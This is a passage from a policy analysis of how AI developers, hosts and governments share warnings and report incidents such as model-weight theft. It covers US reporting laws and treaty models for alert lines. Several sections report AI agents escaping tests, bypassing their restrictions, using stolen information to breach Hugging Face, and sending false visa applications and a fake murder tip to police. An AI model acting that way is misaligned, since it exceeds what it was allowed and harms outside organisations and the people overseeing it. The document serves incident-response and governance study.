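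Making the admission cheaper looks more promising. If a hub withholds the victim's name and shares only the indicators, the cost of alerting rivals might fall from $100 million to $10 million. Sharing would then be cheaper than staying silent whenever the chance of discovery was above 36%, so a company that put that chance at 50% would send the warning even without the threat of a penalty.

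## What the law permits, requires and compels

In the Sunday case, managers and lawyers needed five hours to agree on an alert. Most of what they discussed is the same for every theft, so they could have settled it months earlier. They needed to know whether the company could share what it knew, whether it had to report to an authority, and whether anyone could order the hosting company to act. American law allows most warnings about theft and hacking, but the main legal protection for them expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. The American laws written for frontier AI mostly don't require a company to report a theft that has not yet hurt anyone, and none of the main reporting laws requires it to warn other companies.

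### Whether a company may share

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors on matters such as prices, output and customers. But in 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce the federal antitrust laws, said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The risk is greater when companies act on an alert together. If five developers agree to ban the same customer, the customer can claim they organised a boycott. The sample misuse alert therefore included a request that each recipient handle any match under its own rules.

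Privacy law matters most for misuse alerts, because they concern people. The Stored Communications Act limits when an American communications provider may disclose its customers' messages. In an emergency that threatens death or serious injury, the provider may give the contents to a government body, but no matching exception allows it to give them to a competitor as a warning. A provider can generally share other records, such as network addresses, with private parties. It is unsettled whether the Act covers conversations with a chatbot. A cautious developer can send its rivals the addresses and the sign-up pattern without the user's prompts, and give the prompts to the police if somebody's life is in danger. In the European Union, data protection law accepts network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data, provided the company shares no more than it needs to.

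Trade secrets are easier to protect. A secret keeps its legal protection only while its owner takes reasonable steps to guard it, so a developer should send details of a model's design only under a confidentiality agreement. Few alerts need such details, and the message to the hosting company in the Sunday case didn't even name the model.

Liability worries companies more. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that a candid report may state what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Those facts are as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as they are to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

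The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows, but does not require, companies to share cyber threat indicators and defensive measures with one another and with the government. It shields them from lawsuits over the sharing and exempts the exchange from antitrust law. Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat. The Act also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise violate wiretapping rules, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

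The Act's definition of an indicator includes a description of the information an attacker took, as well as technical traces. The engineer could therefore tell other developers that somebody has copied model weights, as well as give them the address. But the Act protects only the sharing, so the developer can't use it as a defence if a customer sues over a weight server the developer left exposed.

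Congress wrote the Act with hacking in mind, so it covers some AI dangers better than others. The table shows how the Act's definitions apply to five alerts. A court could decide the doubtful ones differently.

| Alert | Does the 2015 Act protect it? |
|---|---|
| An address that received stolen weights | Yes |
| An AI agent has broken into another company's system | Yes, because the definition of a threat doesn't depend on who or what is behind the intrusion |
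| A user got a model to write code for attacking a water company | Probably, because the code threatens the water company's systems |
| A user sought help with a biological weapon | Probably not, because the danger is to people and not to computers |
| A rival is training a copycat model on another model's answers | Doubtful, because the Act excludes conduct that only breaks consumer terms of service |

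The last row may help explain why the companies that share warnings about adversarial distillation were unsure how much antitrust rules let them share. A copier who uses stolen passwords or hacked accounts fits the Act better than one who opens ordinary accounts and asks many questions. The biological case is more worrying because biological misuse is among the most dangerous kinds and the Act gives companies little help with it.

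### An Act that keeps expiring

The 2015 Act was still in force in early December 2026 but was due to expire on 11 December. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported that a short-term funding package had extended it to that date. President Trump signed the package on 2 September, and Congress had not agreed on a new funding deal by 1 December, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. Congress has already let the Act lapse twice, according to *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), published by Bureaucracy Times, a small blog.

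*Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to use the annual defence bill to extend to 2035 the liability protections that companies rely on when they warn each other about hackers. One obstacle is that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Another is that the defence bill is itself in trouble, because members of Congress disagree about the war with Iran and about a budget of more than $1 trillion. Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that negotiators were considering attaching the defence bill to the next stopgap spending bill, which some of the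 leaders responsible for spending opposed.

If the Sunday theft happened on 13 December and Congress had let the Act expire, the engineer could still send the alert, because warning a hosting company about a suspicious address is generally lawful without the Act. Information that companies shared before the expiry would keep its protection. But the company's lawyers would have lost the provision that lets them approve an alert quickly, and would have to consider each law separately at 3 a.m. Developers and hosting companies can prepare by agreeing in a contract not to sue one another over alerts they send in good faith. Such a contract would only partly replace the Act, because it would not bind customers or regulators.

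Companies have also lost legal protection for meetings about threats. In 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismantled the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), where companies and officials discussed threats. It set up a successor 15 months later, the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* explains that CIPAC's liability protections let executives discuss incidents in a group without antitrust or regulatory exposure. The new council's charter omits these protections. Errol Weiss, chief security officer of Health-ISAC, the health care industry's sharing centre, said the government must deal with the legal exposure that keeps companies from talking about sensitive incidents.

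Weiss speaks for companies that would benefit from the protection, but the gap does exist. It matters more for the meetings at which companies agree on phone numbers, triggers and drills than for the alert on Sunday. The meetings cover general weaknesses rather than indicators of a particular threat, while the alert goes from one company to another and falls under the 2015 Act as long as that Act is in force.

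### Whether a company must report

The table lists the main reporting duties that could apply to a frontier developer. The last column shows whether the developer must report a theft of weights before anyone is harmed.

| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Theft without harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Weight theft or loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows greater catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | No |
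| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same definition | 72 hours | State authorities | No |
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Serious incidents, such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" under the Act; under the Code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach and longer for other harms | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, under the Code |
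| China's cyber incident rules | Cyber incidents above a set grade of severity | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators | Sector regulators and police, or the provincial cyberspace office | Depends on the grade |
| US rule under the CIRCIA law, expected in early 2027 | A substantial cyber incident at a company in a critical sector | 72 hours | CISA | Probably |

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI, notes that the California, New York and Illinois laws define a reportable incident identically. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, with thresholds ranging from a bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Arnold and Llerena argue that developers should have to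 report the theft of a model even if no harm has followed.

A developer usually can't see what a thief does with a stolen model. It could therefore know about the theft for a year, tell no one, and honestly believe that it had nothing to report.

The EU's Code of Practice deals with this better. It gives copying model weights out of a developer's control as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, so the five days begin without anyone having to prove an injury. According to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues' *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026), the Code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign it must show another way of meeting the AI Act's binding duties. They also note that reporting an incident under the Code is not an admission of wrongdoing.

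China has the shortest deadlines. If the engineer's company were an ordinary Chinese network operator and the theft reached the reporting grade, the company would have to report by 7 a.m. on Sunday, four hours after she noticed the transfer and an hour before the managers and lawyers in the example agreed to send anything. A Chinese national standards committee also issued separate emergency guidelines for generative AI in September 2025. Zhang and colleagues write that the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, cover model tampering and hidden backdoors, and call for continuous monitoring by providers. But they find that China's rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and describe the country's preparation for AI catastrophes as underdeveloped.

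The American rule in the last row comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) reports that the rule had reached the White House for review by 1 October. It would apply to most companies above a certain size in 16 sectors, including information technology. Reportable incidents would include a substantial loss of confidentiality, a description that fits weight theft well. A company would have to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that an incident had happened, and could add facts later.

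The American laws written for frontier AI would not cover the theft of a frontier model's weights, but a general rule about hacking probably would. That rule applies to the company that suffers the incident. If a developer's agent breaks into a bank, the bank has to report it but the developer may not have to, even though the developer may be the only one that knows.

California may shorten its 15-day deadline. In November 2026 an expert panel convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended cutting it to 48 hours and widening the range of reportable incidents. The legislature could take up new bills from 7 December, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). A 48-hour limit would suit a first report well, but the engineer would still have until 3 a.m. on Tuesday, more than a day after the thief had moved the copy.

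None of the duties in the table requires a developer to warn another company. Under each, the information goes to an authority, which may or may not pass it on. Arnold and Llerena say that some state laws restrict what a state may share from developers' assessments of models they use internally. They also worry that a report could end up with a state agency that has little power to act on it. Whether a developer warns the hosting company, other developers or the victim therefore depends on contracts and goodwill.

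### How the laws apply to the Hugging Face breach

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the harm-based categories didn't apply because nobody died or was injured. That left the deception category. Arnold and Llerena examine its conditions, all of which must be met.

The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. OpenAI's agents bypassed their restrictions and used stolen information to complete the test. But they may simply have tried every available method, and public accounts did not show whether they hid what they were doing.

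The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This condition is arguably met, because OpenAI was testing hacking ability in a closed environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena know, had not planned for an attack on a real company.

Finally, the incident must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, since the breach cost little money and injured nobody. One could argue the opposite, because an agent that finds an unknown software flaw, escapes and attacks a stranger has shown several of the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena conclude only that the duty to report is uncertain. That uncertainty is a serious flaw in a reporting rule, because a duty officer working at night can't settle a question that two specialists left open after studying the case.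 Arnold and Llerena also point out that a company often can't establish deception or increased risk without an investigation, so it often has to investigate before it can tell whether the law requires a report.

Even if the laws did apply, OpenAI would have had to submit little more than the date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena would let regulators refine the definitions and investigate, so officials could ask how OpenAI detected the breach, how hard it was to stop and how quickly it told those affected. Where a full report would interfere with containing an incident, they suggest a simple notice first and the details later. They would let many incidents, including ones like this breach, be reported more slowly. That schedule is reasonable for a report to a regulator, but Hugging Face needed its warning within hours.

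### Washington's demand for immediate disclosure

On 4 October 2026, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal AI policy. Days later it became public that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing, and that a model had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The Force responded that notifying the government and repairing the harm were mandatory and a critical national security duty, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

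The legal basis for this apparent duty is unclear. According to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, the published accounts of the statement don't cover how the government would check compliance or what sanctions a company would face. The White House accord that six companies had signed in September doesn't fill the gap either. It is a single page of voluntary commitments, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at the 15 October meeting where it adopted its charter, according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

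Scott Kupor, one of the Force's vice chairs, pointed to existing law on product liability and corporate responsibility, and said the government wouldn't just wait for companies to say they had done their work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The Justice Department's own task force will organise criminal and civil enforcement and write guidance on how prosecutors should evaluate companies' compliance measures, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). A company that ignores the demand for disclosure probably breaks no federal reporting law, but it gives prosecutors a reason to look at everything else it did, and a court might later treat its silence as evidence of carelessness.

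Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on 17 October that the Force, which he chairs, was considering mandatory reporting. He also said that officials had told Anthropic to help the organisations its agents had affected and to patch their systems, MeriTalk (2026) reported. This is the closest the government has come to requiring a developer to deal directly with its victims. But the instruction applied to one company, came after the event, and set no deadline that others could plan around.

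Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official and another vice chair, is designing the system through which companies will report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. CNA reported that he described progress on national reporting standards at a meeting on 12 November. On 3 December the White House met the companies that had signed the accord and announced several deadlines, none of which concerned incident reports. The companies are to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Force's 120 days run out in mid-February if counted from the adoption of its charter. Meanwhile, companies decide for themselves how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* at the end of November.

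### The voluntary federal practices

The clearest federal text so far is a set of voluntary practices published on 16 October by the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA. It covers preparing for and responding to incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. According to Hoefer, the practices define a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator had put in place, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected. A near miss is an event that didn't become an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

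Under the practices, a company should preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, reconstruct what the agent did, find the root cause and strengthen its controls before restarting the system. The practices also create channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies.

This trigger suits agents much better than California's does. On the facts that Arnold and Llerena describe, the Hugging Face breach would plainly qualify, without any debate about deception or catastrophe. But the definition leaves out events where an outsider directs the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. It also leaves out ordinary theft. If an intruder copies the weights in the Sunday case, that is a cybersecurity incident. It would be a control incident only if an agent copied them on its own initiative.

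A developer could soon have too many federal reporting channels to choose from. Michael's system would take reports of breaches and jailbreaks, the three agencies have channels for control incidents, and CISA alone would receive reports under the CIRCIA rule. CISA's absence from the White House task force makes it more likely that these channels will develop separately. Under the CIRCIA rule, a company need not report twice if it has told another federal agency that has a sharing agreement with CISA. The government should extend that principle to all of these channels, so that the duty officer fills in one form and the agencies forward it to one another.

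### Who would get relief from liability

At the meeting on 12 November, the Force's officials also recommended that federal agencies treat companies more leniently after cyber incidents. Three news reports differ on which companies the officials meant.

*White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) describes a plan to get AI companies to report critical incidents. An unnamed official told Eastland that agencies should limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, because the old standards might be outdated and discourage companies from sharing information. CNA, citing an official statement, describes options for encouraging critical infrastructure providers to come forward without fear of legal consequences. *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* (Geller) describes liability relief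 for companies when an AI-driven attack has overwhelmed their defences.

The last two versions protect the victims of attacks. They are probably closer to the actual advice, because they rest on official statements and because the passage that Geller quotes concerns organisations whose protections were reasonable until recently. That description fits a bank that an AI agent has broken into much better than it fits the agent's developer. A developer should therefore not assume that the relief covers it before reading the text.

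The relief would be limited even if Eastland's version is right, because advice to federal agencies doesn't bind state governments or people who sue. In the week that Newsom's panel published its recommendations, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over cyberattacks that its agents had carried out. He had already subpoenaed the company in an investigation of the incidents, according to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*. A general counsel deciding whether to approve an alert will give more weight to a lawsuit from the company's home state than to a recommendation from an unpublished meeting.

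### Who can order action

Some of the things a sender can ask for in an alert may need legal force. The easiest is preserving data. An American investigator can require a provider to keep stored records for 90 days, and for another 90 on a second request, without going to a judge. If the server is abroad, the police contacts under Article 35 of the Budapest Convention can ask for preservation there.

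Removing a stolen copy is harder. Police with a warrant can seize the server, but they must persuade a judge that it probably holds evidence of a crime, and the server must be within their jurisdiction. The developer can also go to court itself. In extraordinary circumstances, American trade-secret law lets a judge order a seizure without first hearing the other side, to stop a secret from spreading. The applicant must show, among other things, that the person holding the property used improper means to get the secret. An innocent hosting company that owns the server does not meet that condition.

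The hosting company can usually act fastest, because most hosts' contracts let them suspend a customer who breaks the law or endangers others. In the Sunday case, the host could use such a clause to freeze the server at 10:15 a.m., long before most lawyers could get in front of a judge. Developers and hosts should therefore check that these contracts cover suspected stolen weights, and should agree on who pays if the suspicion proves wrong.

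Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can fine a provider that refuses. Newsom's panel wants California officials to be able to order an emergency shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system. It also wants developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, which is worth requiring even if officials never order a shutdown.

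Hersman (2026) recounts in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that on 12 June 2026 the US government made Anthropic take down Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking abilities, and Fable 5, a version of it with safeguards. Anthropic objected that the trigger was a narrow jailbreak that didn't work in general. The company restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman writes that the two sides had no standard procedure or shared set of facts and faced a complicated set of laws, so they made up the rules as they went along. She describes the government's use of its controls as seemingly punitive and arbitrary.

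The episode shows that the government can get a model withdrawn quickly when it wants to. It doesn't establish when the government will do so again or how a company could object, because it ended in a bargain. It also has little to do with theft, because a thief with a copy of the weights can keep using the model after the developer takes it offline.

### The case for a fusion centre

Hersman proposes replacing such improvisation with an AI Threat Fusion Center, a standing body where staff with security clearances from government and frontier developers would share classified information about how hostile groups try to misuse AI. She would give priority to misuse involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

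An intelligence agency may know that a group is looking for a particular pathogen, but it can't see what the group asks a chatbot. A developer may see a series of odd questions about that pathogen without knowing that they match a known plot. By combining this information, the centre could recognise the danger, and the developer could design safeguards around real threats instead of guesses. Hersman argues that existing bodies can't do this because they lack the legal authority, the classified computer systems and the people with high enough clearances. She considers cyber threats better covered because attacks are common and companies already have ways to exchange unclassified warnings.

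Her argument is persuasive for biological weapons, which the 2015 Act barely covers. Real cases are rare, so a single company will seldom learn much from its own records, and the intelligence that would help it is often secret. But the centre would be a poor channel for the Sunday alert, because the engineer and the hosting company's duty officer probably have no clearance, so someone would have to remove the secrets from a warning before either could read it. Hersman herself wants the centre to complement the industry's sharing centres, not replace them. The centre should therefore be able to issue a short unclassified warning within minutes, such as "close this account and call us", and give the reasons later to those allowed to see them.

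Trust is the other obstacle, as Hersman acknowledges. A jailbreak prompted the June order, and developers would be reporting jailbreaks to the centre.

### Duty against candour

Companies and some officials argue that a legal duty to report makes people guarded. They say someone who expects a regulator to read a message will have a lawyer check every word, so the message will arrive later and contain less. Supporters of a duty reply that voluntary notice has already come late.

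The June order provides a basis for putting rough numbers on the first worry. In the earlier example, sharing an ordinary alert about a jailbreak cost the sender $0.5 million, which was worthwhile if the chance of being caught withholding it was above about 3%. Now suppose that the government hears of every such alert, that there is a 10% chance it responds with an 18-day withdrawal, and that the model earns $20 million a day. A withdrawal would cost $360 million, so each alert has an expected extra cost of $36 million. Sharing is then worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is above 67%. These figures are invented, but they show how a small chance of a harsh response can stop a company from sending warnings that used to cost it almost nothing.

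The evidence for late notice is stronger, because it comes from real cases. CNA reported that OpenAI and other companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. But the delays have different causes. An Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police its false tip in July, and Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. Most of the delay came before anyone at the company knew, so a duty to report within 72 hours of discovery would have saved days at most.

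Such a duty would have helped more in the Australian case, where it would have brought OpenAI's notice forward by one to five weeks. The notice would still have come at least 35 days after the agent got in, because OpenAI took so long to detect the breach. A reporting duty needs a duty to monitor alongside it. All the deadlines start when a company learns of an incident, so a company that doesn't have to monitor can avoid them by not looking. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies similarly have a reason to skip risk assessments if only an assessment can trigger a report.

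A small fine won't change much either. Let F be the fine for hiding an incident, and keep c for the cost of admitting it, d for the chance of discovery and V for the value of staying in a sharing group. Reporting pays when

c < d(c + V + F)

In the earlier example of a weight theft, c was $100 million and V was $18 million, so a company would admit the theft only if the chance of discovery was above about 85%. The largest fine under California's law, $1 million per violation, lowers that threshold to about 84%. Many companies obey the law without making this calculation, and those that break it can lose customers and staff as well as money. But the fine will hardly influence a company that is tempted to hide a theft. If legal protection cut the cost of admitting the theft to $10 million, the threshold would fall to about 34%.

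This favours protecting the notice, though not everything it describes. If a developer left a weight server open to the internet, the people it harmed should be able to sue whether or not it sent an alert, but they should not be able to use the alert as a confession. Under the EU Code, a report is already not treated as an admission of wrongdoing. Lawmakers could limit the protection to prompt notices. An engineer who sent an alert quickly would then improve her company's legal position, which would give its lawyers a reason to let her send it without waiting for them.

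The same separation can work for investigations after an incident. The ROOT CAUSE Act, a bill from House Republicans, would create a board within CISA to look for the causes of major cyber and AI incidents. The board would have no power to regulate, and its findings could not be used to impose civil or criminal liability, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. It would open an investigation only after a majority vote, so it could help people learn from incidents but would not speed up alerts. The liability protection would cover only the board's own findings.

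Only Congress could protect the alert itself from lawsuits by states and individuals nationwide. The 2015 Act already protects alerts about cyber threats, so Congress could extend it to cover dangerous misuse and model theft, if it first agrees to keep the Act in force.

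## Alert lines between governments

Even a well-drafted American law on alerts applies only within the United States. In the Sunday case, the thief might live in one country, rent the server in a second and plan to attack hospitals in a third. If the hosting company ignores the developer's call, only the authorities in its own country can force it to act, and the hospitals' government may be the only one that knows which hospitals are vulnerable. The police contact network helps preserve evidence, but China doesn't belong to the treaty it is based on.

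A government may also mistake an AI agent's attack for an attack by another state. Suppose an agent escapes from a test at an American company and gets into the network of a Chinese electricity supplier. The supplier's engineers would see a skilled intrusion from an American data centre. States often attack through rented commercial servers, so the server's address wouldn't show who was responsible. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that such an incident was not deliberate.

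Governments have faced similar problems with nuclear accidents and epidemics, and they wrote treaties for both.

### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1:23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. On the morning of 28 April, a radiation monitor at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, more than 1,000 kilometres away, picked up contamination on a worker's shoes. The Swedes first suspected a leak at their own plant. Soviet media announced the accident that evening, nearly 68 hours after the explosion.

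Five months later, governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It works in four steps:

1. A country has an accident that releases radioactive material, or probably will. The duty to notify begins if the material has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for safety in another country.
2. The country notifies the states that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) "forthwith". The first message covers what happened, when and where.
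3. The IAEA passes the notice to its members and to the other countries that have joined the Convention.
4. The country sends further details as it learns them, such as the cause, the amount released, the weather and the protective measures it has taken. Affected countries can ask for more.

Each country must name a contact point that is available continuously, as must the IAEA, which tests these links in regular exercises.

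The Convention is a good model for an AI alert in that a likely release is enough to trigger notification, without proof of harm abroad, and the first message needs only a few facts. But it requires notification "forthwith" without setting a deadline in hours, and the country where the accident happens judges for itself whether the release could matter elsewhere. Other countries can measure radiation, which partly makes up for this weakness. They couldn't detect a stolen file that way, so a treaty on weight theft would depend much more on the honesty of the country that knows about the theft.

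### Disease outbreaks

The International Health Regulations, which countries revised in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, bind nearly every country in the world. Each has a national focal point, an office that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at all times. When national officials receive a report of an urgent outbreak, they have 48 hours to assess it. Four diseases are always notifiable: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS and human influenza of a new subtype. For other events, officials ask four questions:

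- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to at least two questions is yes, the focal point must notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. A country that takes the full time allowed can therefore give notice 72 hours after the report reached national officials. If it is unsure, it can first consult the WHO confidentially, which works much like an informal early warning.

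The WHO can also act on information from other sources, including news reports. It asks the country concerned to verify the information, and the country has 24 hours to give a first reply. If the country refuses to cooperate and the danger is great enough, the WHO may share what it knows with other governments. The Convention on nuclear accidents sets no such deadline for answering questions.

An AI treaty could copy this structure, with a short list of events that governments always report and a few questions to decide whether they report anything else. The theft of a highly capable model would belong on the list. The reporting deadline would need to be shorter, since the thief in the Sunday case needs only 24 hours to move the copy.

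### Whether countries give notice in time

The best-known test of the health system came at the end of 2019. China had a focal point whose job was to tell the WHO about such outbreaks, but according to the WHO's timeline, WHO staff first learned of the pneumonia cases on 31 December from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January, about a day later than the rules allow. A WHO review committee later found that focal points in many countries lacked the authority they needed.

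South Africa did much better in November 2021, when it promptly reported the coronavirus variant later named Omicron. Within days, many countries banned flights from southern Africa. The regulations try to discourage such reactions but can't prevent them, and health officials elsewhere will have noticed that South Africa's openness led to flight bans. A government that reports an escaped AI agent could similarly face sanctions, or its companies could lose customers abroad.

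In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. The IAEA asked countries in the region whether they had had an accident, and none reported one. Researchers later traced the most likely source to the southern Urals in Russia, which denied responsibility. The levels were too low to endanger health in Europe, so the Convention arguably required no notice. But the country at the source was best placed to know that, and nobody could compel it to explain.

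These are prominent cases, so they can't show how often countries notify others on time. But in Wuhan and the Urals, outsiders found signs of the incident before the responsible government told them anything. A right to ask and get an answer within a day may therefore be more useful than a promise to volunteer bad news. This right suits agent incidents best, because a victim's logs can contain such signs.

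### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed to set up an alert line for AI. US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the idea came up in talks the weekend before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, according to TechSpot's *US and China could start warning each other about dangerous AI incidents* (2026). CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reported that the White House announced the agreement on 25 September and that Beijing did not immediately comment.

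The United States and China "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to the American text quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. The text also says that the two countries established a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), contains the same two commitments but refers to AI rather than SI. The White House said the leaders had agreed on the term SI. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

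The difference in names is harmless as long as both sides mean the same technology, but the lack of a definition of "incident" in either text is a more serious problem. Bessent went a little further in a speech on 10 November, describing a direct channel for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents and saying the wider dialogue should prevent misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). "Serious" implies a threshold, but he did not say what it is. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in the Straits Times preview of the talks, asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash, and who is at each end of the channel.

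The table compares what both governments had made public by early December with the two treaties.

| | Nuclear accidents | Disease outbreaks | US-China AI channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A release, actual or likely, that could matter for safety abroad | Four diseases always, other events after four questions | "Incidents", with no public definition |
| Deadline | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after the assessment | None published |
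| Who answers | National contact points and the IAEA | National focal points and the WHO | Not public |
| Deadline for answering a question | None | 24 hours for a first reply | None published |
| In operation? | Since 1986 | Since 2007 | Not public |

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention the incident channel. The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to involve humans in any military decision that AI makes, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve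 humans, Bessent says*. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails".

That principle is sensible, but it does little for an alert line. An agent that escapes from a company's test is not carrying out a military decision, so the other government would still need somebody to tell it what had happened. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor the military agreement. Wu Xinbo, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, told Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, that working teams now needed to put the leaders' understandings into practice. Those teams would have to start work on the incident channel with the definition and the phone numbers.

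In the interview about the military agreement, Bessent also said that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models. OpenAI's agents had already breached Hugging Face, which disproved this. If American officials assume that every attack is Chinese, their Chinese counterparts have little reason to expect a fair hearing when they report an accident.

### Military hotlines that went unanswered

The American and Chinese leaders have had a direct telephone link since 1998, and the two defence ministries have had one since 2008, but these links have a poor record in crises.

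- In April 2001, a US Navy surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a senior Chinese official who would take their calls.
- Kurt Campbell, then the White House's coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that on the few occasions when Americans had used the hotlines, the phones had rung for hours in an empty room.
- In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled several series of military talks, including those on safety at sea. The two presidents agreed to resume them 15 months later.
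- In February 2023, just after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers. China declined.

But some calls did work. General Mark Milley, then the top American military officer, told the Senate that he had called his Chinese counterpart in October 2020 and January 2021 because intelligence suggested that China feared an American attack. The Chinese general took both calls, and Milley assured him that no attack was coming. An AI incident could cause a similar misunderstanding.

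Most of this record comes from American officials, who have an interest in blaming the other side. Even so, the balloon case shows that a working telephone line doesn't guarantee an answer, because the recipient can show displeasure by refusing the call. When that happens, t(reach) in the time test depends on politics, and it is likely to be longest when relations are worst and a misunderstanding would be most dangerous.

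The AI channel should therefore connect technical duty officers instead of ministers, and the officers should have standing permission to exchange indicators and ask questions. Both governments could agree in writing that answering is not a concession and that neither will suspend the line during a dispute. They could also run frequent test calls, as the police network does. Either government may break the agreement in a real crisis, but the test calls would at least show early if one side had stopped answering.

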